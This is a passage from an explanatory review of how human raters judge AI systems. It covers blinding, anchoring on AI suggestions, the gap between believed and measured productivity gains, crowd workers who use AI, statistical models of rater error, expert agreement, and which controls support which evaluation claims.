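Absolute judgement is most clearly needed when a model must meet a safety threshold. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts and another to 4%, and the developer's limit is 0.1%. Comparing their answers might show that the first model is safer, but not that both exceed the limit. It might not even rank the models by safety, because in about 94% of random pairs neither answer is harmful, and raters would have to choose on other grounds.

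Chen and colleagues suggest asking for both a choice and a separate verdict on whether an answer is acceptable. For safety, that verdict needs a written definition of harm, since a rater's unwritten threshold may shift. Saved answers from earlier rounds can reveal such a shift, but subtracting it automatically would be a mistake. If raters have become stricter because they now recognise a real danger, they should correct the old verdicts by judging those answers again.

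## Blinding and the effect of raters' expectations

A rater who knows that an answer came from a famous model may judge it partly by the model's reputation, whatever form the question takes. Blinding can prevent this. Researchers can hide three kinds of information, and hiding each one removes a different bias.

| Hidden from the rater | Bias it removes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Which model gave the answer | Judging by reputation or loyalty to a company | The rater recognises the model's style |
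| Which experimental condition the answer belongs to | Favouring the result that the rater or the researchers hope for | The answer itself gives the condition away |
| What other people or machines decided | Moving towards an earlier verdict | Raters discuss the items or see a suggested score |

Blinding sometimes requires hiding more than the model's name. Suppose a developer instructs its chatbot to mention deadlines, then asks staff to compare answers from before and after the change. Both sets come from the same model, so the staff must also not know which answers followed the new instructions. Otherwise, they may favour the version their team worked on. Blinding cannot remove a preference for long or confident answers, because raters can see those features in the answers.

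### How a description changes impressions

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* tested how a model's reputation affects the people who use it. The researchers gave each of 162 American crowd workers one of six models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Before using the model, each worker saw a page with its supposed name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the workers saw an accurate page, a third saw one for a weaker model, and a third saw one for a better model from the same company, so someone could use GPT-3.5 while believing it was GPT-5.

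The workers used the model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. They rated the model before and after these tasks. The table shows their average ratings before they used it.

| Model on the page | Useful and easy to use (1–5) | Intelligent (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the real one | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| The real one | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Weaker than the real one | 3.96 | 4.79 |

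The gap between the top and bottom rows is 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random worker from the top row would give the model a higher intelligence rating than a random worker from the bottom row about 68% of the time, and a higher usefulness rating about 62% of the time.

According to one sentence in the paper, raters gave these first ratings before they saw the page, in which case the page could not have caused the gap. That sentence is probably a mistake, because everywhere else in the paper the page comes first, and chance alone would produce such a large gap in perceived intelligence less than once in 1,000 experiments.

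After the tasks, workers who had expected a better model lowered their ratings and those who had expected a weaker one raised theirs, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The main text gives neither the size of the remaining gap nor a significance test for it, so this result is less secure than the gap before use. Still, it is striking that the gap kept its direction, because the workers given flattering descriptions had used weaker models on average. If ratings had followed capability alone, these workers would have given the lower ratings.

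An automated judge's scores for the finished work rose by 0.44 standard deviations for each step up in the model's actual capability. They rose by 0.14 for each step up in the model's description, from understated to accurate to overstated, but this effect was not statistically significant. The reported p-value implies a confidence interval of about −0.11 to 0.39, so the description could still have had a modest effect.

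How well workers did on the tasks did not predict how their impressions changed. The correlation was −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence, and neither was significant. Two other things predicted the change much better:

- whether the model had met their expectations (0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence)
- how much their confidence in doing the tasks with it had grown (0.47 and 0.36).

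The link with expectations is partly built into the questions, since someone who says a model exceeded their expectations is almost saying that their opinion of it rose. The growth in workers' confidence is more informative because it concerns their own ability.

The missing link with performance is less certain, because the performance scores were rough. The automated judge's scores correlated at only 0.30 with human raters' scores, about as weakly as the human raters' scores correlated with each other. Noise in one measure shrinks a correlation:

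observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

If the performance scores had a reliability of 0.30, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.11. Better results may therefore have improved people's impressions slightly.

During the acronym task, workers given flattering descriptions of the model also sent more and shorter messages, and their submissions were closer to the model's own wording. This may be partly because they were using weaker models, which perhaps needed more attempts. But if expectations do change how people write prompts, hiding the model's name only when they rate the finished answers won't prevent that effect.

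### Leaderboards, trials and reviews

The researchers extend their conclusion to public leaderboards, arguing that votes measure how well companies manage expectations at least as much as they measure the models. This goes too far for Arena, because its voters see the models' names only after voting, whereas the workers thought they knew which model they were using. A voter's general expectations of chatbots apply to both answers, so they should mostly cancel out when she chooses between them. They could still affect "both are bad" votes, which became more common as voters' standards appeared to rise.

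The argument does apply to Arena when voters recognise a model from its answers. Suppose a tenth of voters recognise a famous model and always choose it, while the rest split evenly between it and its rival. The famous model then wins 55% of the votes, a lead of about 35 rating points, which is more than the 26 that separated first place from tenth in November 2026. A platform could check how well its blinding works by asking some voters to guess the models before it reveals the names.

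The experiment is most relevant to evaluations in which people know what they are using, such as workplace trials, satisfaction surveys, product reviews and most vibe-testing. If a company announces its "most capable model yet" and then surveys users, the announcement may raise their ratings, or lower them if the model disappoints. The company could avoid this by randomly giving each user either the old or the new model under the same neutral name.

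Where blinding is impossible, the researchers recommend measuring people's expectations beforehand and adjusting for them in the analysis. This is weaker than blinding, because a short questionnaire won't capture everything a person expects. The experiment covered only one session, so it does not show whether the effect of a description lasts over months of use.

### Seeing a machine's verdict first

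People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a tendency called the anchoring effect by psychologists. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested it with a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowd workers read excerpts from community conversations and chose which themes each one contained. The main set had 200 excerpts from New York, mostly about health and vaccination, and 20 possible themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

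Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the form.

| Result | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five workers also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five workers also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
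| GPT-4's score when the workers' labels are the reference | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain text) |

The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the reference labels and adds fewer others. GPT-4's labels were the same in both calculations, so its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 only because the workers' labels had moved closer to them. When the experiment was repeated with suggestions from Llama 3.1, that model's score rose slightly more, from 0.44 to 0.79.

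Workers who saw suggestions also felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They did no better on questions that tested their understanding, though these were easy and may not have detected a small improvement. They also took longer, possibly because they had to rate the quality of the suggestions as well.

The drift may not have been a mistake, since a suggestion can draw attention to a theme that a worker overlooked, and there was no independent answer key to show which labels were right. But such drift can change a study's conclusions. Without suggestions, workers labelled 4 excerpts as showing people basing vaccine decisions on data, compared with 19 when they saw plain-text suggestions.

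When raters have all seen the same suggestion, their judgements are no longer independent, so agreement between them also becomes misleading. Taking suggestions from a model other than the one being tested may not solve the problem. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's (0.62) more closely than unaided workers' (0.44), so if raters' labels moved towards GPT-4's, Llama's score would probably rise too.

Some raters resist bad suggestions better than others. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who labelled tweets corrected many of a model's wrong suggestions. Professional translators removed most, but not all, of the false errors that Riley and colleagues had planted. Even careful raters may check less closely after a long run of good suggestions. It is safest to test a model only on labels from people who never saw its suggestions.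 If researchers want the suggestions to help raters spot omissions, they can record each rater's own verdict before showing the suggestions, and keep both versions.

### Believed and measured time savings

People often judge AI tools by how much time they seem to save. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared this impression with measured working time.

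Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor (a code editor with built-in AI) and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on working time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
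| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that takes an hour without AI would take 48 minutes with it by the programmers' later estimate, but 71 minutes by the measured effect. The margin of error on the measured change in task time runs from +2% to +39%, so even at the lower end the programmers' estimate was 22 percentage points too favourable.

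The programmers also supplied the measured times by recording how long they spent on each task, so the trial doesn't show that people are generally bad at reporting on their own work. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged the difference that AI made, which is harder to judge because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. The trial used random assignment to estimate that difference.

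Screen recordings suggest why the work might have felt faster. With AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. Some said working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for speed. Programmers can't be blinded to whether they are using AI, so expectations could also have affected how they worked, for example by leading them to keep trying a tool that wasn't helping.

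The slowdown was specific to the setting, even with the tools of that time. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 96 Google engineers worked on a complex task. AI cut their working time by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. Becker and colleagues' programmers knew their large projects very well, which left less for AI to add.

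### Later evidence on AI and working time

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones, but both margins of error include zero.

METR considers these estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made people less willing. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back certain tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Expectations thus distorted the result by changing which tasks entered the trial. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helped most, so the true time saving was probably larger. METR thinks AI was likely speeding up these programmers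 by early 2026, but can't say by how much.

A newer design, used in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), doesn't require anyone to work without AI. The study randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used a single task, and because it compared the two models with each other, it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

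AI tools have also improved so much that the 2025 slowdown no longer describes current ones. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, by October 2026 the company's agents could complete an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

People's own estimates have become much larger. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. The same people said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Both answers can be sincere, since a researcher may use AI to build a data dashboard in a fraction of the usual time but would not have bothered to build it otherwise.

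METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value. They may have been more cautious because they knew about the 2025 trial, or their work may have differed. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

The largest estimates come from Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff with access to its best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because staff had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR estimated that Anthropic's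 models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Because the first figure is about individual productivity and the second is about the rate at which models improve, the gap between them does not measure how much staff exaggerated.

It is therefore unclear how much people overestimate the benefit of current tools. METR knows of only one study that compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and measure, its own 2025 trial of 16 programmers. Subtracting that trial's error from a newer survey's result would not give a reliable estimate.

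## How to validate raters and correct for their errors

On average, METR's 16 programmers thought AI had sped up their work when it had slowed them down. Asking 1,600 similar programmers would have given a more precise average, but probably not a more accurate one, because their errors tended to be in the same direction. Studies that rely on many untested raters risk getting a precise but inaccurate average in the same way.

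### When numbers can replace testing

The usual defence of untested raters is that their mistakes cancel out. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, trace the popularity of crowd workers partly to a 2008 study by Snow and colleagues, in which pooled judgements from non-experts matched the quality of expert judgements on several language tasks. The argument has two premises:

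1. Raters make their mistakes independently.
2. On each item, a rater is more likely to be right than wrong.

Suppose three raters decide whether answers are complete, each is right 70% of the time, and both premises hold. All three are right on 34.3% of items (0.7³) and exactly two are right on 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right on 78%. With nine such raters, the majority is right on 90% of items, as often as a single tested rater with 90% accuracy.

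Now suppose every rater misjudges the same 30% of answers, perhaps because a missing deadline is hard to notice in fluent text. The raters agree perfectly, and the majority is right on 70% of answers whether there are three raters or 3,000.

Most real tasks probably fall in between. If raters are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the items but only 30% of the time on the rest, their average accuracy is 70%. Three raters reach 76%. A very large crowd levels off at 80%, because it gets every easy item right and every hard one wrong. The second premise therefore has to hold for each item, not just on average.

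### Checks on raters

In a qualification test, candidates judge items with known answers, and only those who score well enough go on to the main task. Short tests let many weak raters through. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, a rater who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing, but one who is right 70% of the time still has a 38% chance. With 40 items and a pass mark of 32, the weaker rater's chance falls to about 11%.

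Training with feedback can improve raters as well as select them. A rater who rates the grant answer as complete learns from the feedback that it leaves out the deadline and why that matters. Researchers then need new items to check whether the rater has learned to spot omissions, because reusing the practice items would mostly test memory.

Researchers can mix more test items with known answers into the main task to check whether raters stay accurate after qualifying. The known answers should not depend on raters' judgements. For example, a researcher can delete the deadline from a complete response, so that the response is known to be missing information. Some researchers instead choose items on which earlier raters agreed, as Schroeder and colleagues did for the questions that tested workers' understanding in their experiment with AI suggestions. These items show whether new raters agree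 with the earlier ones, so any error the earlier raters shared becomes part of the answer key.

Repeated items test whether raters are consistent with themselves. They cannot expose a rater who overlooks missing deadlines every time.

Attention checks identify raters who don't read the text, typically by hiding an instruction in it to ignore the question and choose a particular response. But a rater can pass such a check, read the whole answer and still not know that one of its claims is false.

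### Screening crowd workers

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) combined several of these checks to find people who could evaluate automatic summaries. They recruited 200 Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) workers, each with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

Workers studied definitions and examples, then explained the instructions in their own words. They judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether everything in the summary appeared in the article, and their answers were checked against the researchers' answers. Workers who made almost no mistakes could move on to a harder task that took about an hour, scoring 40 summaries from 1 to 10 on how well each captured the important information.

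| Stage | Workers remaining |
|---|---|
| Started | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Passed the qualification test | 26 |
| Finished the hour of work | 12 |

The tests rejected 174 workers, so an excellent approval record is weak evidence that someone can do this task. The other 14 either never started the longer task or gave up on it.

Eight of the final 12 then completed a new task, judging how far 120 summaries covered the same information as a reference summary. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.53, compared with 0.08 among 276 unscreened workers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of about 13 unscreened workers would be as reliable as one screened worker. The real number may be higher. When Zhang and colleagues took the median score from groups of five unscreened workers, agreement between groups rose only to 0.19, while the formula predicts 0.30 for averages.

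We can't attribute all of this gap to selection, because the screened workers also received training and had more practice. Each completed 30 sets of summaries, while the unscreened workers completed about two each.

The higher agreement also did not show that the screened workers were right. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores correlated at 0.03 with experts' scores. The confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the workers may have matched the experts fairly well or tended to contradict them. On the same questions, GPT-4's correlation with the experts was 0.83 (interval 0.41 to 0.96). The screened workers agreed significantly with another vetted group, from the recruitment service CloudResearch. The two groups were evidently responding to something in common, but it may not have been what the experts were judging.

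The whole screening process cost $514, but skipping it can cost more. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 crowd workers who judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. This raised the price of 100 usable judgements from $41 to $93, while the same number from local students cost $69.

### Crowd workers who answer with AI

A rater who passes every check may still have used AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 people to complete a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use when someone both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted to using AI.

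In the basic version of the survey, 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academics, showed these signs, compared with 84% on MTurk. All participants on both sites had approval rates above 98%. The signs are not proof of AI use, but a few mistaken flags are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Other estimates for Prolific are similar. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke data from 928 participants in mid-2025 and found that about 9% had submitted answers they apparently hadn't typed. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used AI in some of their survey work. That figure is higher partly because it covers every survey a person has taken.

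AI users may do better than honest workers on a qualification test. In the keystroke study, the flagged participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Xu and Malkin found the reverse on a multiple-choice question about the survey's instructions, which 67% of suspected AI users and 91% of the others got right. The platform may explain the difference, because 41 of Xu and Malkin's 46 suspected AI users were on MTurk, where many may have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. On Prolific, a demanding test could select the people who cheat.

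Unusually fast work may be a poor sign that a crowd worker used AI. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had noticed AI use. Of those 44, 28 treated unusually fast work as a sign of it. But in Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though this difference was not statistically significant.

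Chatbots that complete whole surveys by themselves seem to be much rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, which outside researchers cannot test.

Most of this evidence concerns written answers, whereas raters usually click on a score or a preferred answer. Prolific says its checks for AI-assisted answers work only on free-text questions. Checking for low agreement won't necessarily reveal AI use either. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) replaced some human ratings with a language model's, and agreement fell for fact-checking but hardly changed for films.

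Researchers can ask raters to explain some of their verdicts in writing, and record how they type the explanations. They can also ask them not to use AI. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants who received this request, compared with four of the 50 who didn't, though chance could explain a difference that small. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk worked poorly, because 29% of participants then gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions.

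AI-assisted ratings can be at least as accurate as unassisted ones. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers repeated text-labelling tasks from published papers and matched the original human coders less closely than language models did. But when raters use AI, researchers no longer know whose judgement they are collecting. Raters who consult the same chatbot also share its errors, as do raters who have all seen the same AI suggestion.

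### Estimating error rates from overlaps

When several raters have judged the same items, researchers can estimate how far to trust each one, even without an answer key. The best-known method is the Dawid-Skene model, which two statisticians, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene, published in 1979. It gives each rater a set of error rates, such as the chance of calling an incomplete answer complete. Software estimates them in four steps:

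1. Treat the majority verdict on each item as the provisional truth.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates against these verdicts.
3. Work out new verdicts, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Suppose Ana is right 95% of the time, and Ben and Carla are each right 60% of the time, on complete and incomplete answers alike. Ana calls an answer incomplete, but Ben and Carla call it complete. If half of all answers are incomplete, the odds that this one is incomplete are

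(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.60) × (0.40 / 0.60) = 8.4 to 1

The model therefore sides with Ana, with a probability of 89%, where a simple vote would have gone against her.

It may seem odd that overlaps alone can reveal who is accurate. In this simple case, define a rater's skill as 2 × accuracy − 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. If two raters' errors are independent, the product of their skills equals 2 × agreement − 1. Ana agrees with Ben on 59% of items and with Carla on 59%, while Ben and Carla agree on 52%. The three products are 0.18, 0.18 and 0.04, so

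Ana's skill² = (0.18 × 0.18) / 0.04 = 0.81

Her skill is 0.9, which means an accuracy of 95%.

But −0.9 is also a square root of 0.81, so the three raters would agree exactly as often if Ana were right 5% of the time and the other two were each right 40% of the time. Ruling this out requires assuming that raters are usually right, which is close to the second premise of the averaging argument.

The first premise matters just as much. Suppose four of five raters give the same wrong answers on 30% of items, while the fifth is always right. The four agree on everything, so the model treats their answers as the truth. It then estimates the fifth rater's accuracy at 70% and rejects her answers on the items where she alone is right.

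Zhang and colleagues used a related model, MACE, to estimate the competence of each of their unscreened workers. Keeping only workers above a moderate competence threshold raised alpha from 0.08 to 0.38. A stricter threshold raised it to 0.75, but left ratings for only 18 of the 30 sets of summaries. Some of the improvement is automatic, because removing people who disagree with the consensus makes the remaining ratings more alike. The selected workers' correlation with experts was 0.10, again with a very wide interval.

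### Separating quality from severity

The many-facet Rasch model handles scores instead of categories, and corrects for strict and lenient raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use this version:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives an output the score *k*, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score one point lower. The other terms are:

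- θ, the quality of the output
- δ, the difficulty of scoring well on this criterion, such as accuracy or coherence
- ρ, the severity of the rater
- τₖ, how reluctant this rater is to go from *k* − 1 to *k*.

Each rater has a separate set of τ values, which can reveal someone who avoids the ends of the scale.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, and δ and τ are both 0 for the step from 3 to 4. The log-odds of giving a 4 instead of a 3 are then 1.5 for a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, and 0.5 for a strict rater with a severity of 0.5. When the score is either 3 or 4, the lenient rater gives a 4 in 82% of cases and the strict one in 62%. In the model, this difference comes from the raters' severity, and the answer has a single quality estimate.

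Rater severity can be separated from answer quality only if raters score some of the same items. Suppose one rater judges only model A and another judges only model B. Adding 1 to both the quality of all model A's answers and its rater's severity leaves every predicted score unchanged, so more ratings of the same kind would never show whether model A is worse or its rater is stricter.

The overlap between raters can be indirect, with one rater sharing some items with a second, who shares others with a third. A set of reference items that many people judge links raters more securely. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes a hate speech dataset in which 11,143 people labelled 50,070 comments. Seventy comments have more than 200 ratings each, which links people who otherwise judged different material.

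Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI had collected for its summarisation research. Fifteen trained raters had scored news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, from 1 to 7 on four criteria. Among the models, T5 and another model trained on example news summaries had the highest raw averages, followed by one that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries.

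Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresented the models, but there are reasons to doubt the size of the correction. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they judged, so their general severity should have had little effect on the differences between the raw averages. A simpler statistical model with no term for severity had already moved one of the human-feedback models up a place.

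The researchers also fitted the Rasch model separately for each source, because they could not estimate a single model for all the sources together. A rater's severity could therefore differ between sources, which makes severity hard to distinguish from a low opinion of a particular source's summaries. The researchers call their results a proof of concept, and the new ranking is best read that way.

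Correcting for raters' severity also leaves most kinds of disagreement in place. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a Rasch model to the SummEval ratings by three experts and five crowd workers. The model accounted for severity, but its predictions were still typically off by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

Their results also show that a statistical correction can easily miss a validity problem. The statistical model passed standard checks, with a reliability of 0.86, even though the experts' and crowd workers' scores were uncorrelated. But including the crowd workers evidently changed what the model's quality estimates measured. The estimates had a correlation of 0.41 with those from a group of AI judges when the model used all eight human raters, and 0.69 when it used only the experts.

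Neither Dawid-Skene nor the Rasch model can detect an error that all the raters share. If every rater accepts a false claim, Dawid-Skene treats their verdict as correct and the Rasch model treats the answer as high quality. Only outside evidence, such as a planted error or an official source, can reveal the mistake.

### Whether credentials can replace validation

Expertise helps with some tasks. Professional translators, for example, noticed errors that crowd workers missed. But a credential shows only that someone knows a subject, and they may still apply a particular rating scale inaccurately. Raters' own claims to expertise are even weaker evidence of accuracy. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, crowd workers who called themselves experts in English were right 69% of the time and local students 81%, though the sample was too small to show a real difference.

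Several recent evaluations report how often qualified people agreed. In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians judged whether chatbots' answers to health questions met written criteria, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the results. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared work by AI models and people. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers judged AI-written research proposals. In *MKA* (2026), experts checked whether AI agents' work met precise requirements, such as a correct total.

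| Evaluation | What the experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MKA | Whether work passed a factual check | 99.8% |
| HealthBench | Whether an answer met a written criterion | Unanimous in 77.5% of cases |
| GDPval | Which piece of work was better | 71% |
| TASTE, all first verdicts | Which proposal was better | 53% |
| TASTE, final selection | Which proposal was better | 77% (estimate) |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because the rate of chance agreement differs. HealthBench's physicians decided that the criterion was met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa of only about 0.4. Still, the range from 53% to 99.8% suggests that agreement depends at least as much on the question as on the raters' credentials.

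Correcting for rater severity would barely help with HealthBench, because differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in their verdicts. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% combines real differences between answers with disagreement about the same answer, because the analysis had no separate term for each case.

Adding missing context and clarifying ambiguous wording might reduce disagreement between raters a little more. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but no higher when the medical evidence was uncertain. However, these two problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

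GDPval required its experts to have at least four years of experience and to pass an interview, a training course and a quiz. They typically spent more than an hour on each comparison. Their 71% agreement rate doesn't show how accurate they were. Two experts who were each right 82% of the time would agree that often if each comparison had one right answer and their errors were independent, but experts with different tastes could also agree that often when there was no right answer.

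TASTE went further in trying to improve expert judgements. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals, with four scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues tested each revised preference against the judgements of the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion. This is a good safeguard, because discussion can lead both researchers in a pair to the same mistake.

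Discussion alone did not raise agreement with the other pair of researchers, which was 53% before and 49% after. But among preferences a researcher held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

The 77% estimate applies only to these unusually clear cases. The two proposals in a pair often answered different prompts, so frequently no other researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal separately from the researchers outside the discussion and checked whether the higher score went to the same proposal. The result measures how often experts agree, not how often they pick the better research.

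The researchers classified disagreements in recordings of the discussions. They attributed 17% to someone misreading a proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable.

A test with planted errors could identify experts who misread proposals or overlook relevant work. Testing their expectations would require carrying out the proposed projects and comparing the results. This could take months, and the experts might still disagree about which result was more valuable.

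## Which methods support which evaluation claims

Few teams can spend months checking their raters, and most claims don't require it. A team can list the ways a claim could be false given the ratings it collected, then use only the controls needed to rule those out. The table applies this to eight claims about chatbots that answer questions about government grants.

| Claim | Least control needed | Error that an informal method leaves |
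|---|---|---|
| The chatbot can omit a deadline | One saved answer, with its prompt and model version, checked against an official source | Calling a correct answer a failure |
| It omits deadlines in 2% of answers | Random sample of questions; raters who notice omissions | Bias of unknown size from the choice of questions |
| Users prefer model A | Sample of those users with their own questions; hidden names; random order | Judging by reputation; hearing only from volunteers |
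| Model A is more complete than model B | Same questions for both; written definition; tested raters; hidden names | Credit for length or tone |
| The answers meet a standard | Written threshold; a separate verdict on each answer; tested raters; random sample | Passing the better of two bad answers |
| The model has become worse since March | Old and new answers to the same questions, mixed and unlabelled; several answers per question | Blaming the model for chance or for stricter raters |
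| The answers equal an adviser's work | Margin set in advance; enough items; raters known to notice differences; competent advisers | Taking an unnoticed difference for equality |
| Half the public finds the tone cold | Random sample of the public; a report of the split | Taking volunteers for the public |

### One failure and a failure rate

A single answer that omits a deadline proves that the chatbot can omit one, whether a trained rater or a casual user noticed it and however many good answers came before. But whoever noticed it has to save the whole conversation, including any hidden instructions, so that others can see that nobody asked the model to leave the date out. Someone also has to confirm that the scheme had a deadline.

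That answer gives almost no information about how often the chatbot omits deadlines. Suppose a team draws 100 questions at random from those that citizens ask, and every answer includes the deadline. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The chance falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%, so the team can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this upper limit when there are no failures. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

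The calculation fails if someone improvises the questions. A tester might avoid the complicated schemes where omissions occur, or might seek them out. Nobody knows how the improvised questions relate to the real ones, so 100 clean answers set no upper limit on the omission rate. Deliberately hard questions are still better for a team that wants to find failures quickly.

Raters who miss failures weaken the limit too. If they notice only 60% of omissions, no reported failures in 100 answers means the rate of noticed omissions is below 3%, but the true rate could be as high as 5%.

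### Preferences, qualities, standards and changes

A claim about which model people prefer requires raters from the group the claim describes, and they must not know which model is which. Their accuracy doesn't need testing, because people are the authority on what they prefer. A claim that one model is more complete requires raters whose accuracy has been tested, because people can fail to notice that an answer is incomplete.

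To claim that a model's answers meet a standard, a team has to judge each answer against that standard, since the better of two answers may still be unacceptable. To claim that a model has changed, the team has to rule out a change in the raters. The simplest way is to have the same people judge old and new answers in one session, without knowing which are which. If nobody saved the old answers, the team can check whether ratings have shifted for a model known not to have changed, though this is a weaker test.

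A claim about what a population thinks requires raters from that population, and combining their verdicts can distort the result. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, prove that majority votes overstate the more common view. If 60% of the public finds an answer cold, a majority of nine randomly chosen people will call it cold 73% of the time, and a majority of 25 will do so 85% of the time. Resnick and colleagues recommend comparing a model with one rater at a time and averaging the results.

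### Claims that a model equals human work

Parity claims often rest on a study that found no significant difference. A small enough evaluation can't detect any difference, so failing to find one is not evidence of equality. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about developers' claims that a compressed model is as good as the original.

To support a claim of equality, researchers need to decide in advance how large a difference would still count as equal. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives three steps: set this margin, calculate the 95% confidence interval for the difference, and check that the whole interval lies within the margin. For a claim that the model is at least as good as people, only the lower end of the interval has to lie within the margin.

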